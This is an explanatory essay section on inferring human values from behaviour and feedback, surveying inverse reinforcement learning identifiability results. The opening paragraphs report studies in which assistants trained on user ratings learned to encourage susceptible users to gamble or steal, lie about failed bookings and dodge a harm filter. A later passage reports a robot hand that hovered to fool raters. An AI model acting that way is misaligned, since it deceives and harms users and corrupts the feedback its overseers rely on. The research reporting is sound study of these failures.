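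In the therapy conversations, some simulated users wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal, and rated the model highly for giving it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them and to give the others appropriate advice. It could usually distinguish the two groups using notes that described a user as, for instance, gullible. When the researchers removed the notes and gave both groups identical opening messages, the model had to infer a user's group from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. In another variant, the notes differed only in whether they said the user preferred red or blue, and the model learned to use that difference faster than it had learned to use gullibility.

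This encouragement doesn't match any of the three things Ana's assistant could do. A user who wants to hear that gambling is fine may sincerely give a high rating when told so, without having acquired a new value. The experiment came closest to changing people in conversations with users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The simulation then often gave them a good experience, and their later ratings rose. Even here, the model mainly influenced what users believed and did.

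Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They think "tampering" suits deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as a change in someone's values. The false booking confirmations still count as tampering on the broader definition, which includes tampering with the information behind a rating. But the experiment couldn't have shown a lasting change of values, because the researchers never trained the models that played the users, and each conversation started with a new user. The simulation was also artificial in other ways. For example, the booking tool failed every time. The researchers wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge, and they don't estimate how often it would.

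They also found this behavior hard to prevent. Using safety data for up to 75% of the training examples did little to reduce the harmful replies in the therapy conversations. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them.

Meta has tried related training with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would get a heart, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained a larger model partly on these predictions and compared versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each. Giving the predictions a small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%. The model's tone became more bubbly,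 and with too much of this training it repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often use a heart to end a conversation. Users really gave those hearts, so nobody falsified the record. The test did not measure whether anyone's values had changed.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They distinguish false beliefs from value judgements that are not authentically the person's own. Someone deciding whether to support clearing a forest might wrongly come to believe that it is degraded scrubland, or might know that it is a valuable forest but feel pressed into the view that economic needs should come first. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated,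 those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These users could judge the messages by a standard of their own. Sharma and colleagues define values as deeper guiding principles that persist across situations, and they call a judgement inauthentic if it departs from those values. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because each transcript covers one chat and often doesn't reveal what the person values. A transcript of Ana discussing lasagne after her six months would contain no conflict between her judgements and her principles, because both would have changed.

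## Why behaviour cannot reveal values and rationality together

Suppose nobody tampers with anything, and an observer watches a person for as long as necessary, recording every action correctly and influencing none of them. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from such a record. A general solution would provide a second way to measure values in cases like Ana's, because her shopping, cooking and ratings together would show what she valued at any given time.

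Besides values, behaviour depends on what people believe and how well they turn their values into action. Even an observer who knows both can't fully recover the reward function.

### What stays open when the person is rational

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple example. An agent moves from place A to place B. It may like B, or it may dislike A. We could write the first as a reward of 1 at B and 0 at A, and the second as 0 at B and −1 at A. These rewards differ only by a constant, so no behaviour involving just A and B can distinguish them. If the observer opens a road to a third place, C, the agent's choice can help tell them apart, because an agent that likes B would still go to B, while one that only dislikes A would go to C as readily as to B.

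According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs only a few environments to remove ambiguities of this kind. More environments still can't determine the zero point, which is also undetermined for a reward model's scores. They can't determine the scale either, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best. These two ambiguities do little harm, because they don't affect the person's order of preference.

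A subtler ambiguity, known as shaping, concerns when the rewards arrive. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the person multiplies a reward for each step of delay, and let Φ be any function that gives a number to each state. Replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The best behaviour stays the same. Each state's Φ is added to the total when the person arrives and subtracted when they leave, and after discounting the two cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the person's actions cannot change.

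Suppose a commuter walks from home to the station and then to the office, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Under one reward function, she gets 10 for reaching the office and nothing for reaching the station. If Φ is 5 at the station and 0 elsewhere, the shaped function gives her 4.5 for reaching the station and 5 for reaching the office. From home, the trip is worth 9 under both functions (0.9 × 10, or 4.5 + 0.9 × 5). She gains nothing under the shaped function by walking back and forth between home and the station, because returning home gives her a reward of −5, which after discounting cancels the 4.5. Both functions predict the same walk, even though the first describes someone who only wants to get to work and the second describes someone who is also pleased to reach the station.

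Whether another environment can separate the two functions depends on what earns her the 4.5. If she gets it for arriving at the station, changing the route won't help, because the shaping terms cancel on every route. If she gets it for setting out along the station road, roadworks that send everyone on that road back home would separate them. The original function would then give her no reason to set out, while the shaped one would give her 4.5 each time she did.

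Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the general result that when people choose with a known degree of randomness, two reward functions produce the same behaviour in a given environment exactly when they differ by a shaping term. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much of the reward function behaviour leaves undetermined. With ten states and three actions, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. Perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour supplies only 20, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one, which leaves one number undetermined for each state.

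They also prove that, when rewards depend on states and actions, the behaviour of two people who share a reward function can determine that function up to a constant. This holds if the two people face sufficiently different environments or have suitably different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this.

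However, the observer has to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with two demonstrators in which every guess at their discount factors led to exactly one reward function, up to a constant, that reproduced their behaviour. The observer therefore could not tell from the fit whether a guess was wrong, and about 40% of these functions generalised badly to new tasks. The reward function must also stay the same across environments. A month of cooking with lentils is a new environment, but it may also change how much someone likes lentils. Shehab and colleagues point out that if rewards can change over time, the ambiguity can arise at every time step.

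Boltzmann rationality also leaves the scale of a person's values unknown. It assumes that the probability of choosing an option with value r is proportional to e^(βr), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices determine only the product βr. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. She may value tea one point more and have a β of 1, or value it ten points more but choose less reliably, with a β of 0.1. Observing her in more environments doesn't help if β is the same in all of them, and Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows β. The unknown scale may not matter for an assistant that serves one person, but it matters for one that has to weigh two people's wishes against each other.

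If β can be negative, the choices don't even determine which drink she prefers. With a β of −1 and a one-point preference for coffee, she would also choose tea 73% of the time, because she would tend to pick what she likes less. We rule that out by assuming people usually try to get what they want.

### Beliefs as a second unknown

A man carries an umbrella every day, although carrying it is a nuisance (a loss of 1 point). He may think the chance of rain is 10% and hate getting wet (a loss of 20 points), or think it is 50% and mind much less (a loss of 4). Either way, the umbrella prevents an expected loss of 2 points. Ana's 9 for the lasagne is ambiguous in the same way, because she may believe that a portion has 500 calories or may have stopped caring about calories.

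An observer who knows the rewards can work out the beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then used the direction of the serves to infer what the server believed about the chances of winning. Economists often assume rational expectations instead, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and infer the rewards. Without either assumption, Rawat and Rust's formula gives more than 300 unknowns (rewards, beliefs and the discount factor) for ten states and three actions, while behaviour still supplies only 20 numbers from which to infer them.

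Observing the person in more environments closes this gap only if the observer knows what the person believes about each one. Showing Ana the label on the packet would help, because she should lower her rating if she cares about her health. But this test assumes she reads and trusts the label.

Rawat and Rust also give a reward function that fits any observed behaviour perfectly:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s),

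where π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. For the tea drinker, the logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27 are about −0.31 and −1.31. The Boltzmann rule with β = 1 turns them back into 0.73 and 0.27, which already add up to 1. In this model, the value of a state is the logarithm of that sum, so every state has a value of exactly 0. It therefore makes no difference what the person expects to happen next, and the function fits whatever they believe. It describes someone whose only aim is to do what they were likely to do anyway, and it would fit random button-pressing equally well.

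### A planner and a reward function

Random mistakes are easier to allow for than the systematic ones people make, such as putting things off or underestimating how long a job will take. An observer who treats a repeated mistake as a rational choice will conclude that the person wanted the result.

Every morning a colleague asks Leo what he will have for lunch in the canteen, and Leo says salad. At noon he orders cake. Suppose an observer knows exactly what Leo would say and do in every possible situation, so watching him longer would teach the observer nothing new.

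Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person like Leo as a reward function and a planner. His reward function R gives a number to each action in each state. His planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all his skill, biases and blunders. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for whatever reward function it is given, while an impatient one gives immediate rewards too much weight. A pair (p, R) is compatible with Leo's behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is his observed policy.

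Any reward function is compatible with an agent's behaviour under some planner, where a planner maps reward functions to policies. To prove this, let π be the agent's policy, take any reward function R, and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. R could represent a love of cake, a loathing of it, or an interest only in something unrelated.

Leo's behaviour cannot rule out this planner, which ignores his values altogether, because a planner also specifies what he would do if he valued other things, and his behaviour shows only what he does with the values he has. One could instead choose a planner that is perfectly rational for every reward function except R, for which it returns π, and nothing Leo does could rule that out either.

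Observing Leo in more environments doesn't help, for the same reason. A new environment changes his situation, but it doesn't let the observer feed his planner a known reward function. Observations can rule out particular pairs of planner and reward function. If Leo, alone in the canteen one morning, pays to lock his noon order to salad, he can't be a perfectly rational man who wants only cake. But his behaviour is still compatible with wanting only cake if we assume a different planner.

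*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related result about passive observation. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in one of them. The reason is the same as for the meal-planning assistant and its mirror world. Longer records of the same kind do not change this limit.

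An uncalibrated thermometer presents a similar problem. If its reading is the temperature plus an unknown offset, a reading of 30 could mean a room at 20 and an offset of 10, or a room at 35 and an offset of −5. People calibrate thermometers in melting ice because they already know its temperature. The tennis study had a similar reference point, since it is fairly safe to assume that professionals want to win. Leo's lunch has no such reference point unless the observer assumes one. Leo may still have values, just as the room has a temperature even when the thermometer is uncalibrated.

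### Degenerate pairs, and what an assistant would do

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that anyone can build from the policy alone, without learning anything about the person:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The planner returns π whatever it receives, and every outcome is worth 0. Leo wants nothing and follows a routine.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for doing what was done.** The reward is 1 for the action that π prescribes in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Leo values saying "salad" in the morning and ordering cake at noon, each for its own sake.
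- **An anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward.** The reward is −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Leo hates his routine and always does what he hates most.

The greedy pair is the counterpart, for someone who never acts at random, of the log π function.

A more natural explanation is that Leo values his health but is biased towards the present. Suppose the cake gives him 4 points of pleasure when he eats it and takes away 6 points of health later, while the salad is worth 0. Leo gives half weight to anything that isn't happening now. In the morning, both effects of the cake are in the future, so it is worth half of 4 − 6, or −1, and he says salad. At noon the pleasure is immediate, so the cake is worth 4 − 3 = 1, and he orders it.

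An assistant that maximised Leo's reward function would treat him very differently depending on how it decomposed the same behaviour:

| What Leo values | How he acts on it | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and health, with the cake worth −2 overall | Gives half weight to later effects | Offers to place his order in the morning |
| Cake, and his colleague's good opinion | Perfectly rationally | Orders the cake and doesn't mention it to the colleague |
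| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Has no reason to prefer any lunch, or to bring him one at all |
| Displeasure and ill health, with the cake worth +2 overall | Works against his own aims | Brings the cake, and looks for one that tastes worse |

The bottom row reverses both the values and the planner of the top row. The table leaves out the greedy pair, under which the assistant would try to keep Leo's routine unchanged.

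Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate what can happen when a system optimises for behaviour instead of values. Each day, a recommendation system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Five features of each video, such as genre, appeal to the user's preferences, and another five, such as cliffhangers, exploit the user's irrationalities. A system that knew everything about the users and tried to get them to finish the video succeeded about 77% of the time, but left them an average of about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the video they would most prefer got them to finish it only about 46% of the time, but left them about 3 points better off.

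Both sets of features affect viewing in exactly the same way in this simulation, so we would predict the same viewing if we called the response to cliffhangers a preference and the response to genre an irrationality. The simulation has a right answer because its designers specified which features reflect preferences.

### Changed values or overridden rationality

The same ambiguity arises when we ask whether an assistant has corrupted someone's values. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person who follows one policy when left alone and another, suited to a different reward function, after an agent has interfered. Ana's change from a 5 to a 9 after six months of mockery has this form. In one compatible pair, she is rational throughout and her values change, so the 9 is accurate. In another, she keeps her original values but the mockery overrides her rationality, so the 9 is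 corrupt. In a third, her values change and the mockery also overrides her rationality, in a way that happens to suit the new values. Her behaviour rules out only a rational Ana with unchanged values, who would have kept giving the lasagne a 5.

They define overriding as putting a person in a situation where the person's behaviour scores poorly on their own reward function. Someone has to supply that function first, as with the true reward in the model of corrupted rewards. They also acknowledge the odd consequence that an agent overrides someone even by failing to make them perfectly rational when it could.

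### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually deal with contrived hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but if the points lie on a straight line, we expect the next one to lie on it too. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, is not enough to find a reasonable planner and reward function.

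They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Suppose the shortest program for Leo's policy is a million bits long. Applying p to R in any compatible pair produces the policy. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The degenerate pairs can be built from the policy by adding, for example, a zero reward or a rule for picking the highest score. If that addition takes 100 bits, the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100 bits long, so they are at most 200 bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

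Reversing a reasonable pair also adds very little to its length. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R) with only two extra minus signs. Reversing it again restores the original, so neither pair can be much longer than the other. The reversed pair isn't reliably the longer one either, because a program can store penalties as easily as rewards and search for the lowest score as easily as the highest.

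Banning the three degenerate pairs by name wouldn't solve the problem, because similar ones would replace them. In one such pair, Leo follows his routine indifferently before noon, then values the routine and pursues it greedily afterwards. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem either. The greedy planner normally checks every available action against the policy, but a little extra code can detect this case and run the policy once instead.

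These results show that bad pairs are simple. Occam's razor would prefer them only if the reasonable pair is more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally. A reasonable pair has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. The pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that picking one set of judgements adds information that the policy doesn't contain. They also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for it.

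This is the weakest part of the case. Leo's behaviour is very complex, so a reasonable pair could be complex and still be the shortest way to produce it. His brain may contain something like a concern for health and a weakness for whatever is in front of him, and a program that imitated both might be shorter than any program that left them out. Gorman and Armstrong restate the original argument as the claim that the pair holds strictly more information than the policy. Many pairs lead to the same policy, so knowing the policy doesn't settle which pair produced it, but it doesn't follow that every reasonable pair needs a longer program than the policy does.

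A similar argument would raise a problem for physics, because "laws" that merely list every event could reproduce the whole history of the universe. The real laws also determine what would have happened in other circumstances, which the history alone doesn't. Still, the real laws may be the simplest way to generate the history, and most people would expect simplicity to help us find them.

Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest, its program might be shorter than the others by only the few bits needed to add a minus sign or attach a zero reward. A difference that small depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the reasonable pair for Leo, but its designer would already have to know which pair that was. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their formal results to languages in which the basic operations are short, and acknowledge that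 defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. This doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to predict Leo's lunch, since every compatible pair gives the same prediction, but an assistant that acts on R could damage his health instead of protecting it because of a difference of a few bits.

### Looking beyond behaviour

The theorem is about behaviour, and evidence about how a person reaches a decision might reveal more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because her hand is strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he is so confident. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

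If Alice were a program, we could read her code. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. But the code would reveal which she does only if its variables were named accurately, and a human brain has no named variables. We could also watch Alice in a game where she knows Bob's cards, but inferring her motives from that would again require assumptions about how people act on what they want.

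People make such judgements about each other all the time, and they often agree. Most of Leo's colleagues would probably say that he means to eat well and gives in at the counter. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions did not come from observing behaviour alone.

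## Assumptions that would make values recoverable

An observer who wants to infer Leo's values from his lunches has to take a view about his planner first. For any reward function R, the probability of his behaviour π is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this is undefined until the observer chooses P(p), the probability of each planner before any behaviour comes in. They see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Researchers have proposed several ways to fill the gap. Most of them combine a claim about how people behave, which data can test, with a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake.

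### Noisy rationality

Boltzmann rationality puts all the probability on one planner, which picks better options more often than worse ones. This excludes a Leo who hates cake and always does what he hates most. It leaves the shaping ambiguity, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that little ambiguity remains if the inferred reward function is used only in the environment that supplied the data. The same paper finds that the Boltzmann model can be wrong in several ways and still give a usable answer, whereas the assumption that people always choose the best option must be exactly right. However, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that other mistakes in the model of the person, even very mild ones, can produce very large mistakes in the inferred rewards.

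The assumption of noisy rationality fails when people's errors all go in the same direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

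Behaviour can count against the Boltzmann rule only if it is observed in several environments and the person's values stay the same across them. In a single environment, the log π function that Rawat and Rust describe makes the rule fit any behaviour. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) criticises inverse reinforcement learning for relying on this assumption of stable values. A developer who only wants a system that people will choose can ignore the problem. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that optimising for preferences is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, which means an account of how the person's values produce their choices.

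### Named biases

A known bias can make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their path doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward.

Hyperbolic discounting is probably the bias that researchers have modelled most carefully. An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a reward t days away by γ^t, and a hyperbolic one by 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, some take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting can explain such reversals, which exponential discounting never produces. This is good evidence for the hyperbolic formula, though it depends on the safe assumption that people prefer more money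 to less.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask what an observer could learn from someone if the observer knew exactly how that person discounts the future. In their example, a man can buy a gym membership today (a loss of 1), exercise tomorrow (a loss of 16) and enjoy the benefits the day after (a gain of 30). Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 today, so he buys the membership. Tomorrow, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so he goes home instead.

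A different reward function predicts the same behavior. Suppose he gains 1 from having the membership, loses 1 by exercising, and gets nothing afterwards. Buying is again worth 1 today, and exercising is again worth −1 tomorrow. Suppose an assistant wants to help him plan consistently, counting every day equally. Under the first reward function, buying the membership and exercising is worth 13 in total, so the assistant should get him to the gym. Under the second, he should buy the membership and never use it. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any reward function, there is another that predicts the same behavior but implies a different best plan in nearly every environment of limited length, if the man and the assistant discount the first day's delay differently.

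Their theorem is about behaviour in one environment, and observing him in a new one might help tell the two reward functions apart. If a friend offered today to take him to the gym tomorrow as a guest, and not to let him back out, he would accept under the first reward function and refuse under the second. But the observer would still have to decide which ranking to treat as his values, because today he ranks exercising above going home, and tomorrow he ranks it below. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that "better" no longer has a single meaning here. Calling tomorrow's ranking the bias is a normative assumption, and the hyperbolic formula fits his behaviour equally well without it.

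Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. If we wrongly attribute the student's missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting, we may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Biases learned where the goal is known

One could learn a person's bias from tasks in which their goal is obvious, and then use it to interpret their behavior in other tasks, instead of specifying the bias in advance. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 with simulated agents on small grids. Some agents were rational and others had biases such as impatience or overconfidence, and half of them also chose with Boltzmann noise. A neural network learned to imitate the agents' planning from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more.

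The researchers measured the share of the available reward one would get by acting on the inferred rewards. On average this was 90% for the learned planner, 80% when the network assumed Boltzmann rationality, and 67% when it assumed perfect rationality. But the network planned only approximately, and this lost more reward than learning the bias gained. For a perfectly rational agent, the learned planner got 87% and an exact planner got 98%.

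They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, with no known goals. This worked nearly as well (86%) when the network started out imitating a rational agent, but the score fell to 3% without that start. The version without it was still better at predicting a rational agent's moves on new grids, getting 72% right against 64% for the other. Anyone choosing between the two by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the one that was much worse at inferring rewards.

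The method requires people to plan in the same way across tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. Leo might be patient at chess, where we know he wants to win, but impatient when choosing lunch. We could check whether he plans the same way in both cases only if we already knew what he wanted for lunch.

### What the rater believes the system did

Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using ratings from people who watched it on video. The hand learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked like grasping from the camera's angle. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting such ratings as judgments of what the raters thought they saw. On this interpretation, the high ratings for hovering show that the raters liked grasping, so the system should learn to grasp.

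In their model, a rater looks at an observation o and forms a belief about how strongly each feature f is present in it. The rating is

G(o) = Σ (believed strength of f in o) × (value of f to the rater).

If the observer knows the beliefs, they can work out the values with ordinary algebra. Suppose a child rates four stories. The first has rule-breaking and a moral, and gets −3. The second jumps around in time and has a moral, and gets 1. The third is scary and has a moral, and gets 0. The fourth has three units of jumping around and two of moralising, and gets 4. The only solution is that the child values rule-breaking at −2, jumping around at 2, scariness at 1 and moralising at −1.

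This fails if the rater never notices a feature. If someone rates code but overlooks a security hole in it, their rating gives no information about how much they mind security holes, and the inferred values may even count such holes as good. Adding one sample with a hole that the rater does notice solves the problem, even though they still overlook the first. Lang and Forré also prove that the observer can use a broader belief model than the true one, as long as it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from a large AI model's internal representations, but their paper is purely theoretical.

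This is the right kind of assumption for the lie about Ana's lasagne. If we know that she believed a portion had 500 calories, we can infer from her 9 what she thinks of a 500-calorie lasagne. Data could also support this assumption more easily than most, because we can ask her about the calories, and people have less reason to be confused about such beliefs than about their values. It doesn't help with the six months of mockery, because her beliefs about the lasagne are correct by then. The features also have to be things like calories. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" would fit any rater, but nobody could specify it without already knowing the rater's values.

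### People who are still finding out

Someone new to films may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from the choices of a person who is still learning what they like. The person has a fixed reward function and finds out how rewarding an option is by trying it, while the observer sees only the choices.

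One version assumes only that the person is a no-regret learner, which means their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by copying the person's latest choice, or their latest choice in each state if there are several. But no method is guaranteed to learn more than this. For example, if a viewer ends up watching only thrillers, the observer may be unable to tell whether they like thrillers slightly more than comedies or enormously more.

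The other version assumes a Boltzmann learner, whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth but who continues to choose with some randomness. If the viewer still picks a comedy 27% of the time, an observer who knows the viewer's β can work out the size of the gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that matching the frequencies of past choices recovers the values themselves. They conjecture, but have not proved, that some method would also reproduce the viewer's pattern of choices at a good rate.

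Both versions give later choices more authority, since the person is supposed to be getting closer to a value that was there from the start. This is sensible for thrillers, but for Ana it would mean that she spent six months discovering how little her health had ever mattered to her. We can't tell from her behaviour whether she was learning about a fixed value or acquiring a new one, because her choices would be the same either way.

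### Shared judgements of irrationality

Leo's colleagues would mostly agree that he gives in at the counter. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest drawing normative assumptions from such shared judgements about when someone acted irrationally. These judgements would quickly rule out the interpretation that Leo hates everything he chooses, since nobody thinks of him that way.

They would help less in disputed cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who relied on such judgements would therefore learn about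 the judges as well as about Leo.

Surveys can measure how much people agree about Leo, but people who agree can still be wrong. Their judgements are also behaviour that has to be interpreted. An observer who relies on those judgements therefore has to assume that people are right about Leo and that they mean what they say. We make modest assumptions like these whenever we talk to anyone, and they may be the best available, but they don't come from the data.

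### Acting well for every compatible reward

Another approach is to leave the reward function undetermined and choose an action that is acceptable under all the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward functions that fit the data the feasible set F. For each policy x, they consider the loss L(r, x), which is how far x falls short of the best policy if r is the true reward function. They then choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss:

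x* = argmin over x of (max over r in F of L(r, x)).

The remaining worst-case loss shows how uninformative the data are for the purpose. If this loss is too high, the system should collect more data before acting.

Suppose the two reward functions above are the only candidates for the man with the gym membership. If the assistant gets him to exercise, the loss is 0 under the first and 1 under the second. If it lets him buy the membership and go home, the loss is 14 under the first and 0 under the second. The assistant should get him to exercise, even though it doesn't know which function is his.

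The approach does not help once R and −R are both in the set, because they mirror each other like the two possible worlds of the meal-planning assistant. If V(x) is the value of policy x under R, its losses are max V − V(x) under R and V(x) − min V under −R, which always add up to max V − min V. For Leo, suppose the cake is worth either −2 or +2 and the salad 0. Bringing him cake with probability q has a loss of 2q in the first case and 2 − 2q in the second. The best the assistant can do is toss a coin, for a loss of 1 in either case, and this is true whatever Leo or anyone else has said or done.

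Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by defining the feasible set using a known model of the person, such as one in which the person acts optimally or chooses by the Boltzmann rule. Such a model normally excludes −R. Their method therefore deals with the ambiguity that remains after an assumption about the planner.

### What a learner does when the data are silent

A system that has to act will settle on some interpretation even if the data support several equally well. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured which interpretation language models choose. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of these doctors happen to work in family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants explanations or that the patient wants family doctors.

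In the experiment, a model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. Each time, the user preferred an option that combined one moral value with one surface feature to an option that combined a different value with the opposite feature. For example, the user might choose a formally worded option that avoided harm over an informally worded one that pursued justice. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the surface features were swapped, so that the option that avoided harm was informal and the one that pursued justice was formal. The generalisation rate is the share of predictions that followed the value. Guessing would give 0.50.

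| Model | Generalisation rate | When told to follow the underlying value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The average rate was 0.30, so the models usually followed the surface feature. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25. The rate varied somewhat by value and was highest for tradition (0.51). All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

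Forty examples helped no more than five, because the value and the surface feature explained every one of them equally well. The answer therefore depended on the model's inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that a perfect overlap between values and surface features is a worst case. People who were told the user's value predicted 91% of choices correctly, but their task was easier because the models had to infer the value. The models' low rates count against the hope that a system will supply sensible normative assumptions by default. But the value counts as the right answer here because the test's designers regarded it as deeper than the surface feature.

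### From unidentifiable to unreal

It is tempting to go further and conclude that there is no fact about what Leo values. The argument would run as follows:

1. Behaviour can't determine a person's reward function without further assumptions.
2. Behaviour is the only possible evidence about it.
3. If no possible evidence could determine a quantity, there is no fact about what it is.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner and a reward function, and prove that many such pairs lead to the same policy, so behaviour alone can't identify the right pair. Because their theorem starts from this description, it can't also show that none of the pairs is the right one.

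The claim that facts require possible evidence is too strong. Nobody will ever find out how many times Ana's grandmother sneezed in 1950, but she sneezed some definite number of times. The claim is more plausible in a case like Newton's mechanics, where no experiment could reveal whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Many physicists and philosophers concluded that there is no fact about which it is. The zero point of a reward function may be like this. The conclusion is attractive in such cases because the supposed difference affects nothing at all. Whether Leo loves cake or hates it makes no difference to his behaviour if we adjust the planner to match, but it could still affect what happens in his brain or how he feels when the cake arrives.

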